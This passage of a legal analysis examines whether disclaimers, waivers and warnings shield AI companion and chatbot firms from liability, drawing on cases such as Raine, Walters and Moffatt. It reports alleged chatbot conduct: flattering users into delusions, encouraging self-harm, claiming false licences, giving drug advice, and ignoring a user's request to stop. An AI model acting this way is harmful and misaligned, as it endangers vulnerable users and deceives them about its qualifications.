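- The business is of a type that the public expects government to regulate. California and New York already regulate companion chatbots.
- The company offers its service to anyone who wants it.
- It uses a standard contract that does not let customers pay more to keep their right to sue for negligence.

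Two other features are harder to establish. The service should be very important to the public, often a practical necessity for some people, and customers' need for it should give the company much greater bargaining power. A company could argue that its app is optional entertainment with many free competitors. The user could point to the cost of therapy and the people who have nobody else to talk to. A notice that the app is not a therapist may help the company by making the service look less essential, but advertising that offers help with depression would weaken that argument.

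The sixth feature is that the customer comes under the company's control and so is exposed to its carelessness. An app user is less clearly under the company's control than Tunkl was in a hospital bed, because the user can close the app. Conway rejected a similar comparison in *Garcia* when she distinguished control of a product from control of a person. The user could reply that the company controls the app's responses during a crisis, when the user may be least able to judge them.

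Under *Tunkl*, California courts refused to enforce a waiver for childcare in *Gavin W. v. YMCA* (2003) but enforced one for parachuting in *Hulsey v. Elsinore Parachute Center* (1985). They would probably refuse to enforce a waiver for an app sold as treatment for depression, and might enforce one for a fantasy role-playing app. The app in the sample case is closer to treatment because it has guided exercises for low mood, but it is uncertain whether a court would enforce its waiver.

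*City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) set another limit on these waivers. Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with developmental disabilities and epilepsy, drowned at a summer camp run by the city. Her mother had signed a release that expressly covered negligence. California's Supreme Court held that such a release generally cannot cover gross negligence, which it defined as a "want of even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct.

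A plaintiff suing over a chatbot could argue that it is grossly negligent to release a companion app with no response to suicidal statements, or to ignore repeated reports that the app encourages self-harm. A company that tested its safeguards and displayed crisis lines could argue in response that it took some care, even if the safeguards failed. OpenAI's work with clinicians would make gross negligence harder to prove for harm that occurred after that work.

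### Waivers and defective products

Product liability gives injured users another way around a waiver. Section 18 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), another summary by the American Law Institute, provides that disclaimers and waivers do not defeat an otherwise valid claim for personal injury from a new product. The reason is that ordinary buyers lack the information and bargaining power to negotiate fair limits on their rights. California's Supreme Court had already held in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964) that a car dealer's contractual limits did not protect it from strict liability for a defective car.

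This helps only if a court accepts that the chatbot is a product and that a defect caused the injury. Under the distinction Conway drew in *Garcia*, a plaintiff whose claim rests on a missing age check or a failed crisis detector would have a stronger argument against the waiver than one who objects only to what the chatbot told the user.

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, gives weaker protection. Under section 2-719(3), limiting *consequential damages*, or losses that follow from a defect, for personal injury caused by consumer goods is presumptively unconscionable, but the seller can try to rebut this presumption. The section may not apply to an online chatbot, because a subscription may be a service instead of a sale of goods, and a free account may not involve a sale at all.

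### What companies can still gain

Adults accept risks in return for things they want, so if users understand the risk and can easily leave, enforcing their waiver respects their choice. It may also keep the service cheap, because a company that offers free conversation to millions of people may be unable to insure them all against serious harm. Courts often reason this way in cases on skiing, gyms and parachuting, and many states enforce waivers of ordinary negligence for such activities. Colorado even lets parents waive a child's negligence claims in advance. But Virginia's Supreme Court refused to enforce a triathlon swimmer's waiver in *Hiett v. Lake Barcroft Community Association* (1992), and Louisiana's Civil Code bars advance waivers of liability for physical injury.

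The comparison with recreation has limits. A parachutist knows that a jump can end badly and faces much the same risk as other parachutists. Someone who opens a companion app because they are depressed may not know that its safety advice can weaken during a long conversation, and may be more vulnerable to bad advice than other users.

An arbitration clause can help a company even if the waiver fails. A private arbitrator can still find the company negligent and, if the cap is invalid, award full damages. But arbitration has no jury, allows few grounds for appeal, and creates no public precedent for other plaintiffs to rely on. States also have less power to restrict arbitration clauses than to restrict waivers. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state rules that interfere with arbitration, including a California rule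 that made some class-action bans unenforceable.

A.F.'s case shows how long an arbitration clause can delay a lawsuit. She told the Senate that the company had threatened years of appeals if her family did not agree to arbitrate, and then refused to take part once they filed. The Supreme Court held in *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) that federal courts must pause a case while a company appeals a refusal to order arbitration. The company filed its arbitration motion in March 2025. In October, a judge allowed one child's claims to return to court after the family reported that an arbitrator had found the claims outside the clause, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026).

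### Britain and the European Union

The law is much simpler in Britain, where a business cannot use a contract term or notice to exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. This rule comes from section 2(1) of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. Since 2015, section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act has applied the same rule to consumer contracts and notices, so most users of a companion app would rely on that section. Both laws define personal injury to include impairment of a person's mental condition. A consumer does not accept the risk merely by knowing about or agreeing to such a term.

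A company might try to avoid this rule by denying that it owed any duty, instead of excluding liability for breaching one. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a similar argument in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a case about a surveyor's disclaimer to a house buyer. It held that the 1977 Act also covers notices that would prevent a duty from arising. A British court could still treat "not a therapist" as an honest description of the service when deciding how much care the company owed. The user would still have to prove negligence.

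OpenAI's European terms reflect these stricter rules. The company promises consumers reasonable skill and care and does not limit its liability where doing so would be unlawful. The $100 cap appears only in an addendum for business users.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, does not require proof of negligence. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, which according to the preamble covers AI systems and software supplied through the cloud. A free account can be covered if the company supplies it as part of its business.

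Article 6 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A user with a diagnosed depressive illness could therefore claim without a physical injury, but one who was merely upset by a chatbot's reply could not. Article 15 forbids companies from using a contract to limit or exclude this liability to the injured person.

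The user must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, although courts can presume some of these, for example if the company fails to disclose evidence. The preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product, which could lead to the same dispute as in *Garcia* over whether a harmful reply is a software defect or merely content. The 1985 directive, which still applies to chatbots already on the market, also bans contractual exclusions but does not expressly mention software or psychological harm. A substantial update to an existing chatbot could bring it under the new rules.

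## Does a disclaimer count as a warning that protects the developer?

A company that cannot enforce its waiver can still argue that it warned the user of the danger. An adequate warning normally defeats a failure-to-warn claim, but in a design defect claim it is usually only one consideration.

Plaintiffs often bring both claims. Kristie Carrier pleads each one in strict liability and again in negligence in *Carrier v. OpenAI*, Tech Justice Law Project's June 2026 complaint over the death of Alice Carrier.

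To win a failure-to-warn claim, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the company knew or should have known of a danger and didn't adequately warn of it, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs in *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, another suit over a user's death, allege that OpenAI knew ChatGPT's human-like design hid its limitations and encouraged people to use it in place of human support. A notice that ChatGPT is not a therapist would not warn users of either effect.

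### What makes a warning adequate

Courts look at what a warning says, how prominent it is, when the user sees it and who is likely to read it. A jury usually decides whether the warning was adequate, though a judge can decide a clear case.

Carlton Fields' *Does Florida Recognize a Duty to Warn in Spanish* explains that Florida manufacturers must give accurate, clear and unambiguous warnings. In California, a warning must make the reader aware of the product's dangers, according to Advocate Magazine's *When that which is supposed to heal, does more harm than good*.

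The packaging of a children's aspirin sold in 1986, which Justice Kennard described in *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc* (1993), is a useful comparison. It mentioned reports that aspirin might increase the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious disease, and told parents to consult a doctor before giving the tablets to a child with flu or chicken pox. A leaflet in the box listed the symptoms of the disease and told parents to call a doctor immediately if any appeared.

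"Not a therapist" provides no such information. A user might infer that the app lacks a therapist's skill, but not that it might help them plan to stop their medication. The notice also doesn't tell a user in crisis what to do. A warning comparable to the aspirin label might explain that the app can endorse harmful plans, especially in long conversations, and tell anyone thinking about suicide to stop using the app and call or text 988, the US crisis line.

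James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who drafted the 1998 Restatement on product liability, have proposed requiring plaintiffs to suggest a reasonable alternative warning, according to the legal review site Jotwell. The user in the sample case could write one in two sentences.

Rumberger's *Florida Product Liability Law* reports that a Florida appeal court held in 2022, in a case about keyboard dusting spray, that a manufacturer need not warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about. A chatbot company might therefore argue that it need not warn users because everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. That is a fair answer to a complaint about a wrong date or a misquoted poem, but a poor one when the danger is that safeguards weaken in long conversations, which few users are likely to know.

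A company's other messages can make a warning ineffective. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), California's Supreme Court accepted that heavy promotion of an antibiotic could cancel out the printed warnings about it. A chatbot can contradict a disclaimer more directly than an advertisement can, because it may do so while answering the user's own question. In the variant of the sample case where the chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist, a jury could reasonably find that the user believed that claim, which was later and more personal than the disclaimer.

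Kennard cites the federal drug-labelling law, which requires warnings to be conspicuous enough that an ordinary person is likely to read and understand them. That law does not cover companion apps, but a jury could similarly ask whether an ordinary person is likely to read and understand small grey text under a chat box.

Sign-up notices are particularly weak because users see them long before they may need them. A parent sees the warning on the aspirin box each time they reach for it, but the user in the sample case saw the notice once, six weeks before the crisis. An app can also display a warning when a user mentions suicide, which no printed label can do, so a jury may expect more of an app than of a label.

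A warning protects only people who can understand it. In *Stanley Industries, Inc. v. WM Barr & Co., Inc* (1992), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, two Spanish-speaking brothers had used linseed oil from a can with English-only warnings about spontaneous combustion, and a fire followed. One could not read English and the other struggled with it. The judge left it to a jury to decide whether the label should have used Spanish or symbols.

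Kennard reached a different result in the aspirin case, in which a baby suffered severe brain damage after his mother, who could read only Spanish, gave him the tablets. Kennard held that makers of nonprescription drugs had no duty to warn in foreign languages, partly because people in the United States speak more than 148 languages and printing warnings in all of them would be onerous. This reasoning applies poorly to a chatbot, because the maker of an app that can hold a conversation in Spanish can hardly claim that a Spanish warning costs too much.

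Kennard also explained that statutory requirements normally set a minimum, so a jury can still find that a careful company would have done more. But a court may accept the minimum as enough in the ordinary situation the legislature had in mind. A company that displays the notices California requires for companion chatbots could argue that they are enough, although this argument would be weaker if the company knew of a danger the notices do not mention.

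### When the user never read the notice

A plaintiff can lose a failure-to-warn claim by admitting that they did not read the warning. Rene Leoncio sued a manufacturer after his ladder gave way. He testified that he had never read the ladder's labels, then changed his account after the manufacturer asked for summary judgment. In *Leoncio v. Louisville Ladder, Inc.* (2015), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Florida law and rejected his claim. It reasoned that a label's inadequate wording cannot have caused an injury to someone who did not read it.

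The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied the same rule under Louisiana law. Justice Kennard of the California Supreme Court likewise found no causal link between the wording of an aspirin label and a child's illness, because the child's mother had neither read the label nor asked anyone to translate it.

Some courts have limited the rule because it would be unfair to let a company benefit from hiding its warning. In *Rhodes v. Interstate Battery System of America Inc* (1984), the court held that a plaintiff who had not read the warning on a battery could still claim that the companies should have communicated it more effectively. In *Camden Oil Co., LLC v. Jackson* (2004), Georgia's Court of Appeals likewise treated a warning's location and presentation as separate from its content.

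This exception helps people who never noticed the warning more than people who chose to skip it. In *Henry v. General Motors* (1995), a man saw a yellow sticker on a car jack and knew it was a warning, but did not read it. The Eleventh Circuit held that General Motors had communicated the warning and that his decision not to read it was the legal cause of his injury.

A user who clicks past a clear warning in an app is in much the same position as Henry. The user has a better claim if the warning was on a help page they never opened, since the company could easily have put it in the chat.

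The user in the sample case has a different argument, because the app displayed no warning of danger. Whether they read "not a therapist" matters less than whether they would have followed a real warning. Some states presume that a user would have, but the company can try to prove otherwise. For example, if the chat logs showed that the user had dismissed several suggestions to call a crisis line, a jury might doubt that a warning would have helped.

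A plaintiff who loses the warning claim may still have a design claim. The trial judge in *Leoncio* had allowed the design claim to continue, although the Leoncios later dropped it.

### The two tests for a defective design

When a chatbot counts as a product, as it did in *Garcia* for claims about the app's design, courts use one or both of two tests for defective design.

Under the *consumer expectations* test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), reproduced in Open Casebook, California's Supreme Court held that this test does not apply when people cannot know from ordinary experience how safe a product should be. For example, drivers know that a car should not explode at a traffic light, but not how well its wheel assembly should withstand a particular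 collision.

Ordinary users can probably judge that an app sold for comfort should not encourage them to harm themselves, but they may not know how reliably it should detect a veiled reference to suicide. A prominent notice can lower their expectations of an app, and advertising can raise them.

Under the *risk-utility* test, a court compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. Under section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement, which uses this test, the court considers whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and whether leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. Relevant factors include the likelihood and severity of the harm, the warnings, the expectations created by marketing, and how the alternative would affect cost and usefulness. According to *Restatement Third, Torts*, an article on the new rules, the overwhelming majority of courts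 had chosen risk-utility balancing.

State rules on design defects differ in ways that could decide a chatbot case. California lets plaintiffs use either the consumer expectations test or the risk-benefit test where it fits. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and refused to require every plaintiff to prove an alternative design.

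The allegations against OpenAI fit a design claim. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs in the twelve coordinated San Francisco cases allege that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design", meaning it tends to agree with users, and that it is missing safety features.

### Why a warning does not usually excuse an unsafe design

The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) concerned a far better warning than any notice in the sample case. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre onto a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded. A conspicuous label on the tyre, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air, warned against this combination and against leaning over the tyre while inflating it. Martinez leaned over it anyway, and he mistakenly believed the rim was the right size.

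He argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, the wire-reinforced edge that holds a tyre to its rim, and did not claim that the label was inadequate. Competitors had adopted a stronger bead by the early 1980s, and Goodrich did so in 1991, a year after making this tyre. The jury found the tyre defective, and the court upheld the finding.

Goodrich had relied on comment j to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under that comment, a seller may assume that people will read and follow a warning, and a product that is safe if they do is not defective. The Texas court preferred comment l to section 2 of the 1998 Restatement. Under comment l, warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design", so a company that can reasonably remove a risk through design generally has to do so when a warning would leave much of the risk in place.

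Warnings depend on people's behaviour. Some users never see them, some are not paying attention, and others have too little motivation to obey. A Goodrich engineer agreed at trial that people may miss a warning but will always encounter the design. These problems are greater for someone in a mental health crisis, who may be least able to follow a warning just when they need it.

Warnings still count in the company's favour. The Texas court accepted that a jury could consider how few accidents had involved tyres with the new label. In *Hansen v. Sunnyside Products* (1997), a California appeal court similarly called an adequate warning "but one factor" in a design case. Under comment l, an adequate warning is normally sufficient if no reasonable design would remove the risk. That could matter a great deal to chatbot companies, because no developer can yet guarantee that a chatbot will never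 produce a harmful reply. A clear warning may be all the law requires for the danger that remains after reasonable safeguards.

Some states have not settled the question. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article in a South Carolina lawyers' magazine, describes an obvious conflict between the two comments. A court that still follows comment j could reject a design claim because the product carried a good warning. A bare status notice would not qualify, because it gives the user no safety instruction to follow.

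### Safer designs for an AI companion

A plaintiff who has to prove a reasonable alternative design must identify a specific change that would probably have prevented the injury. The table lists four possible changes.

| Design change | Danger it could reduce | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| **End role-play in a crisis** | A character stays in the story and treats the user's despair as part of the plot | Software misreads some fiction as a crisis, and a sudden change of tone may hurt |
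| **Limit session length** | Safety advice weakens as a conversation grows | A user with nobody else to talk to loses contact at a bad moment |
| **Hand over to a person** | The chatbot keeps talking when the user needs human help | Staff are expensive, and users may not want a stranger to read their chats |
| **Block claims to hold a licence** | False credentials lead a user to trust bad advice | Filters miss some claims and may interfere with harmless fiction |

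Preventing chatbots from claiming false credentials is probably the easiest change to defend. It takes little away from users, who can still talk to a fictional therapist as long as the chatbot answers truthfully when they ask whether it is licensed. But the change would not help a plaintiff who never asked about credentials or relied on them.

Session limits are harder to justify. The Texas court agreed with Goodrich that a manufacturer should not be liable for rejecting an alternative that would create an equal or greater danger in other circumstances. A company could argue that a strict limit would create such a danger by cutting off isolated users in the middle of a crisis. The plaintiff might do better to propose that the app suggest a break, or check its replies more strictly as the conversation gets longer.

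Handover could range from connecting the user to an existing crisis line to employing counsellors around the clock. A court is more likely to consider the cheaper option reasonable, especially for a small company.

Evidence that other companies already use a safeguard helps show that the safeguard is practical, as it did against Goodrich. A company's own later improvements can help too. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the usual restriction on evidence of later improvements does not apply to strict liability claims. Plaintiffs bringing such claims in California could try to rely on OpenAI's October 2025 changes, but they would have to prove that the technology was available earlier.

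### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The clearest American example of disclaimers helping a chatbot company in court is a defamation case. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a false summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and a trial judge granted the company summary judgment on 19 May 2025.

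One of the judge's three independent reasons was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT had also told him during the chat that it could not open his link and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

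Those chat messages came much closer to an adequate warning than "not a therapist" does, because they appeared during the task and gave the reason the answer might be wrong.

The other two reasons had less to do with disclaimers. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut an expert who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. He also admitted he had suffered no actual damage. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to learn much from, but adds that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, this type of lawsuit has no future.

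Walters had warned against that result in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. He argued that "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" should not defeat a claim, and compared OpenAI to a gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and repeats it anyway. The comparison has some force, but it ignores that the only person who received the story about Walters did not believe it.

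### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt believed what Air Canada's chatbot said about fares and won a case against the airline. Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

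Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. He found that the airline owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and had breached that duty. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for information from its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

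The chatbot's reply included a link to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so he did not decide whether well-drafted terms would have protected it. His decision also does not mention any notice that the chatbot might be wrong. The decision therefore supports holding a company to its chatbot's statements, but does not show that a clear disclaimer would have failed.

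### How a user in distress differs

Neither ruling binds an American court hearing a claim over an AI companion, and the facts differ in several ways, most obviously in whether the user believed the chatbot. Riehl doubted its reply, while Moffatt reasonably trusted it. Someone in distress may accept that chatbots make mistakes in general but still trust one that has seemed kind and sensible for weeks.

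Checking the reply is also harder. Riehl could look for the real lawsuit, and Moffatt could at least have followed a link. A depressed person has no document to check if the chatbot says their family would be better off without them. If they ask the chatbot whether they can trust it, it may invent credentials, as some chatbot characters did when journalists and consumer groups tested them.

The accuracy notices in *Walters* worked because defamation requires a false statement that a reader could take as fact. Much of the harm alleged against AI companions does not depend on a factual error. A notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does not address encouragement to self-harm, which is not true or false the way an accusation of embezzlement is. A design claim also does not require that the user believed a false statement.

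*Moffatt* is a closer match when a chatbot makes a claim about the service itself, because the company knows whether a licensed clinician is involved and whether its staff can read the chats, just as Air Canada knew its own refund policy. American law also lets people sue over careless false information that leads to physical harm, under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. A user who stopped treatment because a chatbot falsely claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist could rely on that rule, although the company would point to any notice that contradicted the chatbot.

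The judge in *Walters* refused to find OpenAI negligent merely because it had released a product that it knew could make mistakes. A user who proves only that chatbots sometimes give dangerous replies could still lose for the same reason, so plaintiffs will probably need experts to explain which safeguard a careful company would have added and how it would have changed the conversation.

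## What have the private lawsuits decided so far?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a disclaimer protects a company from claims over chatbots and mental health, though people have filed many such lawsuits since 2025. Judge Conway did not mention disclaimers in *Garcia*, and the parties then settled. Most of the pending cases are against OpenAI in California, where judges have ruled mainly on procedure. The complaints and OpenAI's responses show how each side intends to use the disclaimers, and they suggest that causation may decide more of these cases than duty.

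### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On 22 October their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed the *First Amended Complaint*, which also covers what OpenAI did after the suit began, such as introducing parental controls.

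The parents allege that ChatGPT took on "the role of confidant and therapist", responding with empathy and asking open-ended questions about their son's feelings. They blame changes in the instructions OpenAI writes for its models. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for certain content about self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which told ChatGPT to let users in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation". According to the parents, OpenAI moved self-harm from the list of forbidden content to a section on taking extra care in a February 2025 revision.

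The parents describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote covers only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. OpenAI can therefore dispute how much protection it removed. The February 2025 revision also continued to bar the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

That revision also required ChatGPT, in a risky situation, to "provide a disclaimer that acknowledges a lack of expertise", suggest precautions and give only generic advice. OpenAI could cite this as evidence that it planned for disclaimers when users were at risk. But the parents allege that Adam's chat logs often contain no warning, and a jury would probably care more about what ChatGPT did than about what its instructions required.

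### The claim of unlicensed therapy

The Raines also allege that OpenAI practised psychology without a licence, which section 2903 of California's Business and Professions Code forbids. The section defines psychotherapy broadly, as using psychological methods to help someone change feelings, attitudes or behaviour that are harming them or holding them back. The parents allege that OpenAI did this through ChatGPT's open-ended prompts and "clinical empathy". They also say that California generally requires a parent's involvement when a minor receives counselling, and that ChatGPT bypassed this protection.

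A "not a therapist" notice does not directly answer this allegation, which concerns what ChatGPT did, not what OpenAI called it. However, winning on this point would bring the family little money. The Raines use the allegation of unlicensed therapy to support a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, not as a separate claim. That law lets private plaintiffs challenge a business practice that breaks another law. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the state's Supreme Court confirmed that they can obtain an injunction and restitution, but not damages. For the Raines, restitution would mean the subscription fees Adam paid. A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property, so a user with a free account might be unable to bring this claim.

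The injunction the Raines are seeking could matter more. It would make OpenAI verify users' ages, automatically end conversations about suicide methods, alert parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and display prominent warnings about psychological dependence. The Raines are asking for a disclaimer that names a danger, so they do not object to disclaimers in general.

To win damages because a company had no licence, a plaintiff would have to connect the missing licence to the injury. One possible route is negligence per se, which Garcia based on a Florida child-protection law. According to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, four of the first eight California cases use that theory, though not necessarily with licensing law.

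Courts have not always accepted this connection. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor without a medical licence. New York's highest court held that the missing licence was not in itself evidence of negligence, and that the patient had to show a lack of proper skill and care. The state legislature later changed that rule for unlicensed medicine. Outside New York, a chatbot company could still argue that its replies would have been the same with a licence. A plaintiff could answer that licensing exists to keep untrained providers away from people in crisis.

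### OpenAI's answer and its terms of use

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. In an answer, a defendant sets out its position but does not ask the judge to decide anything. The company called Adam's death a tragedy and argued that his full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI supported this argument by saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it.

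OpenAI also relied on its terms of use. These required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, banned the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and forbade users to bypass its safeguards. Under the terms, people used the service at their own risk. OpenAI argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

A ban on a particular use of a product differs from a status notice, a warning or a waiver because it tells the user what the company forbids without explaining what could go wrong. In California, misuse is generally a complete defence to a product liability claim only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, though a user's own fault can reduce the damages. A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests that OpenAI foresaw such use. The consent rule has a similar weakness, because the Raines allege that OpenAI let minors open accounts without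 checking their age or whether a parent had agreed.

The rule against bypassing safeguards may be more useful to OpenAI. If a user got past a refusal by disguising a request as fiction, the company could argue that its design worked until the user deliberately defeated it. The Raines anticipate this argument by alleging that OpenAI should have warned families how easily users could bypass the safeguards.

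Some courts are also reluctant to blame a suicidal person for self-harm that someone else had a duty to prevent. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's Supreme Court did not let a hospital's staff use a patient's self-harm to reduce their liability, because their duty included protecting her from it. The Raines could use that reasoning only if a court found that OpenAI had a comparable duty to Adam.

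### How far the cases have progressed

Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve of the California cases in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases and barred further proceedings on challenges to the complaints until a trial judge was appointed for the whole group. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the Judicial Council of California then ordered the cases coordinated in San Francisco. No court appears to have ruled on a demurrer since, and none of the cases appears to have reached a verdict.

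Coordination puts shared evidence and legal questions before one judge, so a single ruling on duty or on OpenAI's terms could affect every plaintiff. Most of the cases probably involve adult users. The original petition covered eight cases, five of them concerning deaths, and only two of the users, Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, were minors. The adult users and their families cannot avoid the terms by arguing that a child made the contract.

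*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. The group expects the new suits to join the coordinated cases. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to a Tech Justice Law press release (2026).

Judges have made at least two other rulings, both in April 2026. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions about her, and both estates sued OpenAI. OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate because of the mother's case in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg refused because he found that the state case would not resolve every claim. The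 Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he saw two separate questions: whether ChatGPT's design caused the mother's death and whether it caused her son's suicide.

The other ruling came in a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. State judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was meant to prevent harm, and Kahn did not decide whether OpenAI was liable for what had already happened.

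### Suits over medical and psychiatric advice

Rita Chesterton, a 49-year-old from Pennsylvania, began asking ChatGPT about her mental health after her human therapist suggested that she might be autistic. In a suit against OpenAI filed in March 2026, she alleges that ChatGPT flattered her and validated increasingly irrational beliefs until she had a psychotic episode on a family holiday (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). Like the Raines, she alleges unlicensed psychotherapy under the Unfair Competition Law. She is also suing Microsoft, OpenAI's largest strategic partner.

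OpenAI could argue that someone with her own therapist would not mistake ChatGPT for one. That argument would weaken a claim that it deceived her about its credentials, but her main complaint concerns the effect of its replies. She also alleges that she repeatedly asked ChatGPT to stop ending its replies with follow-up questions or suggestions, and that it kept going back to them. If the chat logs confirm this, OpenAI would find it harder to blame her for the long conversations.

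The most detailed allegations about disclaimers come from Scott Winters, a pastor from Florida, although his case concerns physical illness. In Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, he describes asking ChatGPT in October 2024 why part of his thigh went numb. ChatGPT explained when to seek medical attention and said it was important to consult a healthcare provider. Winters alleges that such disclaimers became less frequent as his conversations grew longer. ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed a disorder, drew up a recovery plan and encouraged him to stay in a recliner and limit his movement. In July 2025, he nearly died of blood clots in his lungs. He says his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused them. He accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, as CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* also reports.

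The early disclaimers could help either side. OpenAI can point out that ChatGPT's replies had included reminders to consult a professional. Winters can answer that when the reminders stopped, he had reason to think ChatGPT now had enough information about his case to advise him. The early replies also show that ChatGPT could produce such reminders, so OpenAI would need to explain why they became rarer as the advice became more specific.

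David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He stopped taking a prescribed mood stabiliser with ChatGPT's support and then spent weeks in hospital, according to an account of his complaint in Samanyolu Haber's *ChatGPT'nin tıbbi tavsiyesi hastanelik etti* (2026). Two Character.AI characters gave the same kind of advice in the consumer groups' test.

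Michael Lines survived a suicide attempt during a manic episode in 2025. He had told ChatGPT that he had bipolar disorder, but his lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* that it reinforced his religious delusions and did not direct him to professional help. A user's disclosure of a diagnosis is a reason for the company's software to respond differently.

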